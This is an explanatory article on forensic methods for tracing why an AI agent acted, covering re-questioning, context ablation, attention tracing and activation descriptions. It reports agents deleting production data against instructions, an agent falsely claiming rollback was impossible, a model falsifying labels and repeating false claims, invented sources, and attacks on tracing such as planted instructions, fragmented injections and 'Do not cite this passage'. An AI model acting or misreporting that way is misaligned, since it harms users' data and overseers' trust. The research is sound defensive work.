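Investigators with a copy of the context can question the same model many times. They restore the context as it stood just after the harmful action and cut everything later, because a subsequent complaint or apology could shape the answer. They disable the tools, insert a question as the next user message, and sample an answer. They repeat this from the same point, perhaps 50 times for each wording of the question.

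In the invoice case, investigators could ask the agent why it paid without having anyone phone the supplier. In other wordings, they could ask whether the email or the payment notes influenced it. As a control, they could ask about something that almost certainly didn't matter, such as the color of the supplier's logo. If the model often agrees that the logo was a cause, its agreement that the email was a cause is very weak evidence.

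If 30 of 50 answers to the open question name the payment notes, the rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That margin applies to how often the model would give this answer, not to how likely the answer is to be true, because a model can be consistently wrong. In Anthropic's interviews with Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances, the model rated its own state very consistently, yet the concern it raised most often was whether its reports about itself were valid. It noted that it might answer positively only because it was trained to.

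The main weakness of the procedure is that the acting model may only be inferring what a careful reader could infer from the transcript. Investigators can check this by giving the same transcript and question to a different model. If both models give the same explanations at similar rates, the acting model's answers add little to a reading of the transcript.

The acting model may be able to draw on information that another reader lacks, because it recomputes nearly the same internal numbers when it processes the same context again. Davies and Bearman cite *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, in which Mayne and colleagues evaluated 18 leading models and found that the models' explanations of themselves help predict their behavior. This makes the acting model's answers useful for choosing what to test, but identifying what caused one action is harder than predicting behavior in general.

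A model may also stick to a false account. In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When asked follow-up questions, it sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld corrections. Models are also likely to agree too readily. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert falsehoods that seemed harmless. If an investigator opens with an accusation, the model's agreement may reflect the accusation more than what happened in the run. Claude models have also answered questions about their own incidents, so their answers can be compared with other evidence.

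### The Replit and PocketOS confessions

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's AI agent. He had told it to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted his production database, which held the app's live data. When pressed, the agent wrote that it had made a "catastrophic error in judgment" and had "panicked", Tom's Hardware reported. According to Analytics India Magazine, the agent said it had panicked when it saw an empty database and had assumed its command would be safe.

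The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, according to his posts reproduced by LatestLY. But the rollback worked, and Replit had documented that the feature covered database changes, as The Stack pointed out. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin thought the agent might have made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

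So the agent's account was false on a point that anyone could check by trying the rollback. Its statement about the empty database is also testable, because the log should show whether a tool returned an empty result before the deletion. But no log entry could confirm that the agent "panicked", a common human explanation for a rash act. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, pointed to the more practical problem that an agent working in development had been able to delete production data. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically.

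A similar confession followed a data loss in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds, with one command to Railway, the company's hosting provider. When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had broken all of its principles and had "guessed instead of verifying", according to the version quoted by the Freedom of the Press Foundation. In a longer extract in Ubiratã Online, the agent also wrote that it had acted alone to "fix" a credential mismatch and hadn't read Railway's documentation.

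The agent could have written most of this seemingly full explanation by comparing its safety rules with the log of what it had just done. A list of broken rules doesn't explain why the agent broke them this time. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* warned readers to be cautious because the chatbot had supplied some of the details itself. The company eventually recovered its data.

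Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, finds a mundane explanation more useful. The agent had found an access token in an unrelated file. The token allowed it to delete production data, which PocketOS hadn't realized, and Railway didn't ask for a second confirmation. These facts explain how the deletion was possible, but not why the agent chose to delete anything.

An apology can be even less informative. A Claude agent that deleted a law professor's syllabus and lecture notes while renumbering pages blamed its "own carelessness", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Carelessness is a trait, so an investigator can't remove it from the context or change it there. The PocketOS agent's remark about the credential mismatch is more useful because it suggests an experiment. Investigators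 could restart the agent in a sandbox just before the deletion, with and without the mismatch, and count how often it deletes the volume.

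## Removing parts of the context to measure their influence

The invoice agent wrote that two agreeing sources made a phone call unnecessary. Investigators can test this explanation by ablation, which means removing the email, the payment notes or both from the saved context and measuring how much less likely the model becomes to make the payment. They don't need the original tools, because the model only computes the probability of the recorded action without carrying it out.

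### Leave-one-out

The simplest version, leave-one-out, removes one component at a time:

influence of a component = log P(action | full context) − log P(action | context without the component)

The model assigns a probability to each token of the recorded action, and the product of these is the probability of the whole action. This product shrinks quickly as the action gets longer, so researchers usually compare logarithms instead. The difference between two logarithms depends only on the ratio of the probabilities, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as a rise from 0.1 to 1. A component can therefore score highly even if the action was still very unlikely with it in place, so investigators should report the probabilities as well.

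Investigators also have to choose which part of the action to score. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) shows how to score any stretch of a model's output, given everything the model wrote before it. An investigator could use this to score the account number separately from the decision to pay. If every text containing the account number is removed, the number's probability falls to almost zero because the model can't guess it.

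To isolate the phone call, suppose that the attached invoice also shows the new account number and stays in the context throughout. The investigators remove only the email's message and the payment notes, and they leave out the agent's later reasoning about them. They then measure the probability that the agent pays without phoning:

| Email's message | Payment notes | Probability of payment |
|---|---|---|
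| Present | Present | 0.90 |
| Removed | Present | 0.88 |
| Present | Removed | 0.87 |
| Removed | Removed | 0.05 |

In plain probabilities, leave-one-out gives the email a score of 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 and the notes a score of 0.90 − 0.87 = 0.03. These low scores suggest that neither text had much influence, although the agent would almost never have paid if both had been removed. The scores are low because each test removes only one text, and the other is almost enough on its own to make the agent pay.

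An attacker can create the same situation by planting a message several times. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) inserted a malicious instruction at five random points in long documents and used each method to identify the five most influential passages. Only about a fifth of the passages identified by leave-one-out contained any part of the instruction.

### Testing combinations

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, take combinations into account. The investigator adds the components to the context one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each one raises the probability of the action. A component's Shapley value is its average rise over all the orders. With two components there are only two orders:

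| Order | Rise from the email | Rise from the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Email first | 0.87 − 0.05 = 0.82 | 0.90 − 0.87 = 0.03 |
| Notes first | 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 | 0.88 − 0.05 = 0.83 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.42 | 0.43 |

The two values add up to 0.85, which is the whole difference between having both texts and having neither.

Shapley values also have a weakness, because they can be nearly the same whether or not each text was a but-for cause of the payment. If the agent had needed both texts, with a payment probability of 0.90 when both were present and 0.05 otherwise, each text would have a Shapley value of 0.425, practically the same as before. Leave-one-out distinguishes the two situations, because it would give each text 0.85 if the agent needed both. With only two suspect texts, investigators can avoid the problem by reporting the probability of payment for all four combinations.

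Calculating exact Shapley values requires testing every combination of components, which becomes impractical as the number of components grows. Twenty components have more than a million combinations, so researchers estimate the values from a random sample of the orders in which components can be added.

ContextCite makes several copies of the context, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half, and measures the probability p of the original output for each copy. It converts p to log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, and fits an equation that adds up a weight for each sentence present. These weights are the influence scores. The fitting procedure pushes small weights to zero, which suits the task because an output usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 copies were enough for a context of 98 sentences. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on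 prompt injections, it ranked the planted instruction first more than 95% of the time.

Removing parts of the context can also identify a passage that the model misread. If the model acted on a misreading, nothing in the context supports the action, so a search for supporting evidence might find nothing. Removing the misread passage still changes the outcome.

In the invoice case, fitting this equation to all four combinations, without shrinking the weights, gives weights of about 2.5 for the email and 2.6 for the notes, so the method detects both. But an equation that adds up separate effects can't accurately describe two texts that duplicate each other. It predicts a probability of 0.68 with the email alone, while the model's actual probability is 0.87. Investigators can look for this error by checking the predictions against combinations they left out of the fitting. Sampling also becomes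 less informative as the number of copies grows, because fewer random contexts omit all of them. With two copies, a quarter of the contexts omit both, but with five copies, only one in 32 omits them all.

### Searching a long context

TracLLM reduces the work by testing groups of passages. Suppose a context has 200 passages and the investigator wants the five most influential. TracLLM divides the passages into eight groups of 25, scores each group as if it were a single passage and keeps the best five. It splits each of these in half, scores the ten new groups and again keeps five. After six rounds, each remaining group is a single passage.

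TracLLM runs this search once with each of three scoring methods: leave-one-out, an estimate of the Shapley value, and a test that shows the model each text or group alone. Each search produces its own list of top passages, and a passage's final score is its highest from the three searches. Wang and colleagues ran TracLLM on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, with five copies of the instruction planted in documents that averaged more than 10,000 words. Precision is the share of named passages that contained any part of the instruction. The ranges cover three datasets.

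| Method | Precision | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 17–21% | 182–464 |
| ContextCite, 500 random contexts | 72–90% | 362–648 |
| Shapley values, 5 orders | 68–79% | 418–1,043 |
| Shapley values, 20 orders | 93–98% | 1,703–4,280 |
| Each text alone | 94–98% | 4–5 |
| TracLLM | 94–98% | 359–645 |

Showing the model each text alone was as accurate as TracLLM, because every copy of the instruction was enough by itself, and it was about a hundred times faster. This method fails when texts work together. In another test, one planted text gave Bob's favorite phrase and a second told the model to output it. Testing each text alone found 14% of the planted texts, and TracLLM found 95%.

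Wang and colleagues also retested the attack after removing the five passages TracLLM had identified. With three copies of the instruction planted, the attack succeeded in 77 to 96% of cases before the removal, depending on the dataset, and in at most 3% afterwards. They repeated the check on a healthcare agent with three poisoned entries among the 50 in its memory, and success rates fell from 74–93% to at most 7%. Investigators should run this check whatever method they use, because removing all the suspected passages together reveals joint influence that leave-one-out misses. If the harmful output persists, they can search the remaining context.

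The paper also proves that the search, when it uses Shapley values, finds all the responsible texts if any one of them is enough to produce the output or if all of them are necessary. The proof assumes that the investigator asks for at least as many texts as there are causes, and that the output depends on them in an all-or-nothing way. It doesn't cover mixed patterns, such as an agent that needs an email and either of two documents.

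TracLLM's scores are better for ranking texts than for dividing influence among them. When TracLLM estimates Shapley values, it averages only the largest 20% of the rises, because a text often has a visible effect only in certain combinations. If an investigator kept only the larger of the two rises in the invoice case, the email would get 0.82 and the notes 0.83, which add up to nearly twice the total effect of 0.85.

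Asking a model to cite its sources takes much less computation than removing parts of its context, but an attacker can easily sabotage it. On one dataset of poisoned documents, GPT-4o identified 88% of the malicious texts. When Wang and colleagues added "Do not cite this passage" to those texts, GPT-4o identified only half of them.

### Revealing the run in order

Qian and colleagues make use of the fact that an agent reads its context in a fixed order. Their method reveals the run to the model one component at a time and records how much each addition changes the log-probability of the final action:

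likelihood gain of component i = log P(action | components 1 to i) − log P(action | components 1 to i − 1)

The invoice agent read the email first, so in plain probabilities the email gets 0.87 − 0.05 = 0.82 and the notes get 0.90 − 0.87 = 0.03, as in the first row of the Shapley table. If the agent had found the notes first, they would have received 0.83 and the email only 0.02.

The likelihood gain shows when the payment became likely, which helps investigators follow how a run developed. But a low gain for a later component is poor evidence that the component was harmless. The notes score 0.03 only because the email had already caused nearly all of the increase in the payment's probability. Without the email, the notes would have raised that probability to 0.88.

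The method then scores each sentence in the high-scoring components by adding two numbers. The first is how far the log-probability falls when the sentence is removed. The second compares the log-probability given that sentence alone with the log-probability given everything up to that component. The second number helps when sentences repeat each other, because a repeated sentence can still give a high log-probability on its own.

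Qian and colleagues tested this on eight runs of Llama-3.1-70B, seven of which they designed themselves. Five people marked the sentences they thought most likely contributed to the final action, and the researchers kept only those that all five marked. The method ranked a marked sentence first in 94% of cases, compared with 81% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. These percentages match 15 and 13 out of 16, so the difference is probably two cases. The paper compares the methods only on sentences and illustrates the ranking of whole components with case studies.

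One case study shows how ablation can contradict an agent's own account. A user asked for a training manual based on a report and described the report's main findings. The agent couldn't find the report but wrote the manual anyway, saying it had used "alternative sources". The user's request had the highest influence score, which is consistent with the researchers' conclusion that the agent had invented the sources and built the manual from the prompt.

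### Accuracy on larger benchmarks

Likelihood gain did less well in two larger benchmarks from 2026. Chen and colleagues compared it with leave-one-out on 1,349 runs in which the agent did its intended task, did something unsafe or refused a request. Language models drafted the labels for the causes, and people reviewed them. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled primary cause first, with separate results for causes immediately before the behavior and earlier ones.

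| Behavior | Position of the cause | Runs | Leave-one-out | Likelihood gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | Immediately before | 189 | 85.2% | 41.3% |
| Unsafe action | Earlier | 342 | 36.8% | 30.1% |
| Refusal | Immediately before | 205 | 94.6% | 18.0% |
| Refusal | Earlier | 204 | 44.6% | 12.7% |
| Intended task | Immediately before | 117 | 100% | 100% |
| Intended task | Earlier | 292 | 12.0% | 46.9% |
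| All | | 1,349 | 53.7% | 36.9% |

The perfect scores mean little, because in those runs only the system instructions and the user's request came before the action. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out's accuracy fell by more than half when at least one other component came between the cause and the action. Chen and colleagues suggest that the steps in between offer competing explanations. Those steps may also repeat the content of the cause, in which case deleting the original has little effect.

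Some of the unsafe runs also have labels for intermediate steps. Leave-one-out was fairly good at finding the steps that carried out the harm, placing 64 to 90% of them among its top three components, depending on the source of the runs. It placed only 21 to 29% of the steps through which the attacker's influence had spread in the top three. Investigators usually have more need to find these steps, because the log already shows how the agent carried out the act.

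A3Bench, the benchmark from Liu and colleagues, has 1,396 questions about actions in simulated runs, such as which policy an action was based on or where one of its values came from. GPT-5.6 drafted the answers and people reviewed them. At least one reviewer flagged 17.6% of the items, always because another source was also plausible, and the reviewers then agreed on one answer. The main test used 1,041 questions about runs of GPT-4.1. The researchers had no access to that model's internals, so they ran every attribution method on three small open-weight models with two to three billion parameters.

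| Method | Correct source ranked first | Average passes through the model | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 32–45% | 41 | 10–13 |
| ContextCite | 37–42% | 64 | 10–16 |
| Likelihood gain | 0.1–26% | 41 | 6–7 |
| The researchers' gradient method | 38–57% | 3 | 2–3 |

The gradient method estimates how sensitive the action is to each token, so it doesn't need a separate test for every component. A system that combined the three small models, with a fourth to settle disagreements, found the correct source 64.5% of the time and took 7.4 seconds. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which simply read the run and the question, found it 60.4% of the time and took 14.1 seconds.

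The comparison disadvantages the ablation methods because they scored the action as a whole, without the question as input. The labels also record the visible basis for an action, but nobody tested whether removing that basis would have changed what GPT-4.1 did.

Repeated information also caused errors here. On questions about where a value came from, the combined system was right 36.5% of the time, compared with 67.7% for Claude. In 73.3% of the combined system's errors on these questions, it chose a later mention of the value. In one run, a tool returned a customer's new ZIP code at step 12 and the agent reused it at step 17, but the system named step 17 as the source.

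### What to remove and what to put in its place

The way investigators divide the context can determine the result. Leave-one-out gives the email and the payment notes a score of 0.85 if they are treated as one component, but no more than 0.03 each if they are treated as two. When investigators know that one text is a copy of another, they should test the two together as well as separately.

Dividing the context more finely can hide a cause in the same way. If three sentences in the email each say that the bank change is confirmed, removing any one of them may make no difference. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) reports that a paragraph's influence closely tracked the sum of its sentences' scores, with a correlation of 0.97. Those tests used factual questions about Wikipedia articles, where an answer often depends on a few separate facts. This pattern fails when an attacker repeats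 a message. Investigators should choose how to divide the context before they see any scores, or they may be tempted to pick the division that supports their theory.

Investigators also have to decide what to do with the agent's own reasoning. If they delete both the email and the notes but keep the sentence in which the agent concluded that nobody needed to phone, the payment may remain very likely because the model can still read that conclusion. Leave-one-out would then attribute the payment to the reasoning. Keeping the sentence tests only whether the email influenced the payment other than through the reasoning. To measure the email's full influence, investigators have to remove the later steps that depend on it or let the model write new ones.

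Investigators can delete a component or replace it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose deletion and note that a placeholder would also be possible. If the component is a supplier's email saying that its bank details have changed, deleting it compares the run with one in which the supplier never wrote, while replacing it with an ordinary message about the same invoice tests the effect of the claim about the bank details. Even a placeholder such as "no message found" gives the agent information and could make it more cautious. If deletion and a realistic replacement give similar results, the conclusion doesn't depend on which one was used.

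### When the model gives no probabilities

When a service returns only text, investigators can run each version of the context many times and count the payments. This works well for large effects, since twenty runs of each version would easily separate a payment rate of 90% from one of 5%. Small effects need far more runs. If the rates were 90% and 88%, investigators would need about 1,900 runs of each version to bring the margin of error down to the two-point difference.

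TracLLM can also work from text alone by measuring how closely each new output resembles the original. With GPT-4o-mini and three planted instructions, it found 90% of the malicious passages. Text similarity is a risky measure for actions, though, because two payment calls to different accounts can have almost identical text.

Another option is to compute the probabilities with a stand-in model. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel had smaller Llama models score answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The influence scores from an 8-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.94 with the large model's own scores, and even those from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. Together with other shortcuts, stand-ins made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster. However, the stand-ins belonged to the same model family as the original, and all the tests were on question answering.

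A3Bench includes runs by an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, so Liu and colleagues could compare stand-ins with the model that had acted. Some stand-ins rarely chose the same action as Qwen3.5-9B but matched the labelled sources better than Qwen3.5-9B itself did. Stand-ins are therefore useful for finding relevant passages, but the labels describe the visible record, so matching them isn't good evidence of what caused another model's action. If a stand-in would have phoned the supplier in nearly every run, its scores are weak evidence about why the invoice agent didn't.

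When the original model provides probabilities but takes a lot of compute to run, investigators can use a smaller stand-in model to shortlist passages, then score only those with the original. In the AttriBoT tests, the 8-billion-parameter model's top ten passages included 85% of those with unusually high influence on the large model.

### Contexts the agent would never meet

One objection to ablation is that it tests the model on contexts it would never meet in real use. After a careless deletion, the transcript might show the agent opening an email, receiving nothing and then discussing what the email said. A drop in the payment rate might then reflect the incoherent transcript, not the influence of the email. The objection applies especially to ContextCite because it removes about half of the sentences each time.

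The objection is weaker when the edited context could have occurred naturally. Removing a planted document from a set of search results leaves the results that the model would have received without the attack. Wang and colleagues provide evidence that models then behave much as they would have if there had been no attack. On three datasets of poisoned documents, the attacker's answer appeared in 39 to 68% of cases before removal and 7 to 19% afterwards, compared with 5 to 17% without any attack. In the invoice case, investigators could make the context look as if the email had never arrived by deleting it along with the tool call that opened it, its entry in the inbox listing and every later step that mentions it.

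Revealing the run in order avoids gaps, since every stage is a context that the agent actually had. But it measures how likely the payment was at moments when the agent would have been doing something else. Just after the employee's request, the natural next step was to look for invoices, so an immediate payment would have been unlikely whatever the email contained. Part of the later rise may only reflect the run reaching the stage where payments happen. The method also can't show what the agent would have done with the notes but without the email. Investigators need to know this when either text alone might have been enough, and they can only find out by editing the context.

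Investigators can also measure the effect of deleting text at all by removing a harmless passage of similar length from the same place, such as an unrelated email. If the payment rate falls as much as it did when they removed the fraudulent email, the drop reflects the deletion rather than the email's content. Letting the agent continue from the edited point produces later steps that fit the new context, but it takes more work because the tools have to respond too.

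## Tracing influence through attention and other internal signals

Ablation is slow because the model has to process a new version of the context for every test. Investigators who have the model's weights can instead run the model once on the original context followed by the recorded action, and save the intermediate numbers it computes. Some of these numbers indicate which earlier tokens the model drew on when it produced the action. They take much less computation to collect than ablation results but are harder to interpret.

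### What an attention weight is

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and updates that vector layer by layer. Attention is the mechanism that moves information between tokens during these updates. At each position, the model computes a query vector q and compares it with a key vector k for every token so far. It then turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

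weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)], where sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

Here d is the length of the vectors. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model then mixes information from the three tokens in those proportions.

Each layer computes attention several times in parallel, in units called attention heads. Every head has its own queries and keys, and heads do different jobs. Some copy text directly from the context. Qwen2-1.5B, a small model, has 336 heads. For an action of 20 tokens and a context of 10,000 tokens, it computes about 67 million attention weights between the two.

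The simplest way to turn these weights into a score for an email is to average them over all heads, all tokens of the action and all tokens of the email. An investigator can score every other component the same way and rank the scores.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Attention weights were once widely presented as a guide to which words mattered to a model. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on a range of language tasks and found that the weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance. They also found very different weights that gave the same predictions. They concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

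Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this experiment had detached the weights from the network that computes them and treated each one as independent. An alternative set of weights may work in theory even though no trained model would compute it. They also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), however, they partly agreed with the finding about poor correlation.

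For an investigator, the poor correlation is a more serious problem than the alternative weights, because it suggests that a high weight may be weak evidence of influence. The alternative weights matter less because the investigator needs to know what the model did with the weights it actually computed.

Later researchers checked attention scores against ablation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses two such checks. The first removes the five highest-scoring parts of the context and measures how far the log-probability of the output falls. The second removes many random sets of parts and tests whether the summed scores of the remaining parts predict which sets leave the output most probable. Attention scores that pass these checks can be used to predict the results of ablation with less computation. Plain averages of attention pass for some models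 but do badly for others, such as Phi-3.5-mini.

### Learning which heads to use

An unweighted average of attention across heads treats every head as equally informative. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a kicker's field goals using a report on a football game, giving distances of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head put high weights on those numbers in the report, while two others concentrated on text that seemed unrelated.

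Their method, AT2, therefore learns a coefficient for each head:

score of a component = sum over all heads of (coefficient of the head × its attention to the component)

To find the coefficients, the researchers ran 32 random ablations on each of 2,000 examples, much as ContextCite does. They then chose the coefficients that made the scores best predict the probability of the original output after each ablation. This takes about 64,000 passes through the model, but it has to be done only once per model.

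Once AT2 is trained, scoring a new output takes less than half the time of a single pass. Ablation needed at least 32 passes for similar accuracy. AT2 consistently beat plain averaging and gradients, and it worked about as well when trained on general instruction data as on the task itself.

Training AT2 takes 64,000 passes, enough for 2,000 attributions by ablation at 32 passes each, so it would be hard to justify for one incident. AT2 makes more sense for a developer who investigates the same model repeatedly.

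Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to trace a model's final answer to sentences in its chain of thought. This could help in the invoice case, because investigators can trace attention only from tokens the model wrote, and the phone call the agent never made left no tokens. They could trace the payment to the sentence concluding that nobody needed to phone, and then trace that sentence to the email and the payment notes. This would explain why the agent wrote the sentence, but it may have paid for other reasons.

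### Handling repeated texts

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) identifies two other faults in plain averaging. The first is noise. Attention within a passage tends to collect on a few tokens, often periods, where the model may be gathering information about the whole sentence. Including the less informative weights on the other tokens dilutes the score.

The other fault is dispersion. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so when several texts prompt the same output, each gets a smaller weight. Suppose the fraudulent email would get 0.40 of one head's attention on its own. If the payment notes match the query equally well, each text gets only 0.29, and with five such texts, each would get 0.15.

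AttnTrace selects 40% of the passages at random, places them before the recorded output and runs the model. It scores each selected passage by averaging the attention on the five tokens in it that receive the most. It does this for 30 random selections, adds up each passage's scores and divides by 30. About 60% of the selections that include the email leave out the notes, so the notes can't draw attention away from the email.

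The researchers compared the methods on Llama-3.1-8B. One set of tests reused TracLLM's long documents with five planted copies of an instruction. The other used five false documents that an attacker had written for the model to find in a search. Precision is again the share of the five passages identified by a method that were malicious. Each range covers three datasets, and AT2's times exclude training.

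| Method | Precision, planted instructions | Seconds | Precision, false documents | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 5–8% | 7–11 | 11–33% | 1–2 |
| Leave-one-out | 17–21% | 182–464 | 24–34% | 19–33 |
| Plain average of attention | 72–81% | 2–3 | 75–87% | Under 1 |
| AT2 | 86–95% | 3–4 | 60–66% | 1–2 |
| Each text alone | 94–98% | 4–5 | 74–87% | 2 |
| TracLLM | 94–98% | 359–645 | 78–89% | 96–144 |
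| AttnTrace | 96–99% | 19–44 | 89–96% | 6–9 |

Even plain averaging did far better than leave-one-out, because duplicate texts split the attention but each still gets some. AT2 did worse than plain averaging on the false documents. Wang and colleagues suggest that the most useful heads may differ between tasks, which would make coefficients learned on one kind of text unreliable on another.

AttnTrace also works when texts depend on each other. In tests where two malicious texts produced the output together, it found 98 to 99% of them, compared with 91 to 98% for TracLLM. However, if the email and the notes both scored high, investigators couldn't tell from the scores whether the agent needed both or either was enough, and would still have to test that by ablation.

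### Texts written to escape tracing

An attacker who knows that investigators use attention might try to write a text that controls the model but receives little attention. Wang and colleagues simulated such an attacker, who had full access to the model and could optimize the wording automatically for both goals. They made the attacker's task easier by limiting their method, AttnTrace, to one layer. The attack still succeeded in 94 to 98% of cases, and AttnTrace identified the malicious text every time. The optimization could not reduce attention to the malicious text to the level of ordinary passages while keeping the attack effective.

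This is encouraging, but the researchers tried only one kind of optimization, with a single malicious text at the end of the context. A different optimization might succeed where theirs failed.

Splitting an instruction into pieces was more effective. The researchers scattered four fragments through a long document, with directions for the model to join them. When AttnTrace flagged five passages, it found 77 to 87% of the malicious ones, and 78 to 84% of the passages it flagged were malicious. Flagging ten passages raised the share found to 88 to 98%, but more than half of the flagged passages were harmless. The longer list is usually better when investigators will test the passages by removing them.

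### Attention in agent runs

Most of these tests used documents and questions, while an agent's context contains a lot of structured tool output. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, show how much this difference can matter. They tested Attention Tracker, a detector that measures how much attention the model gives to the user's instruction and to the data it is reading. A shift toward the data is supposed to indicate an injected instruction.

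The usual accuracy measure, AUROC, is the chance that the detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Attention Tracker averaged 0.97 on short single-turn prompts but 0.57 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools. The detector relies on attention to the user's instruction falling during an attack, but with Qwen2-1.5B it rose in about 42% of the heads when an agent was attacked.

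Kawasaki and Lee then trained a classifier that gives each head its own weight and can use shifts in either direction. It reached 0.94 on AgentDojo after training on other AgentDojo runs, but no more than 0.65 after training on any other data. They had only 51 AgentDojo samples, so the exact figures are uncertain, and detecting an attack is a different task from tracing an action. Still, anyone using AT2 on an agent should check its scores against ablation on runs of the same kind.

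### Gradients

A gradient measures how quickly the log-probability of the action would change if the vector representing an input token changed slightly. A single backward pass, working from the output back to the input, computes the gradients for all the tokens. Investigators can then add up the absolute values of the components of each token's gradient to get one number per token.

An investigator usually wants to know what would have happened without a whole email. Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, which can be very different. If the payment notes alone were almost enough to make the agent pay, a slight change to the email would barely affect the probability of payment. The email could then have a small gradient for the same reason that it gets a low leave-one-out score.

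Gradients had low precision in the AttnTrace comparison, which suggests that raw gradients are a poor guide in long contexts. They can be more useful after further processing. The gradient method in A3Bench, for example, matched labelled sources better than ablation did. Combining gradients with attention can also help. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that Serrano and Smith found in 2019 that attention multiplied by its gradient was better than attention alone at predicting which words mattered.

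Computing gradients also takes a lot of memory. When Qian and colleagues tried it on agent runs, the computation ran out of memory on the long ones, so their results for the method cover only the runs where it finished.

### Attribution graphs

Attention and gradients connect an action to earlier text without showing what the model did with that text. Attribution graphs are meant to show the steps in between. They use sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a small number of learned patterns called features. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Researchers then use gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular output.

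*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict.

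The log alone can't show where the model's answer, 491, came from. In the attribution graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model was reading the problem, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active at the tool's output. Both influenced the answer, but the first had the stronger effect. The model had apparently worked out the answer before it called the tool and then relied on its own result.

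The links in such a graph are estimates, but investigators can test an important one by suppressing the feature and checking whether the output changes. The feature labels may also be wrong or too broad, because a person or another model assigns them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder may also have no feature for the concept that mattered, and the graph would then omit that concept without showing that anything is missing.

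### Putting activations into words

A natural language autoencoder produces a written description of an activation. It consists of two models that start as copies of the one under investigation. The verbalizer receives a single activation and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor sees only that text and tries to reproduce the activation. Researchers train the two together, rewarding the verbalizer for descriptions that allow a close reconstruction:

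fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction / average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and a score of 1 is perfect. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. But a description can identify an activation without explaining it (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026), and the training does not reward descriptions for being true.

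A stronger test is to edit the description and see whether the model's behavior changes. In one experiment, the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. With the system prompt removed, it always gave an odd number, so this ablation had already identified the cause.

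The descriptions mentioned that even numbers were rewarded, which suggested how the prompt had this effect. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to Opus 4.6's activation at one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. Such edits don't always work, and an attempt to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" succeeded only about half the time.

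Descriptions can also suggest which ablation to run. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, including one that mentioned vodka. The descriptions had referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, which suggested that the word was not the trigger, even though it looked like the obvious one. When the researchers replaced it with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They eventually found training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers were still in the original language.

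The main danger is invented content. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions' claims about the input text and found that a substantial share were false, and that this share did not fall as training continued. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names, quotes and other details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers had nothing to check claims about the model's reasoning against, so the error rate for those claims is unknown.

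The meaning of a description also depends on where it appears. In the arithmetic case, references to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive. An investigator who quoted the word "deception" without giving its position would suggest that the model had planned it.

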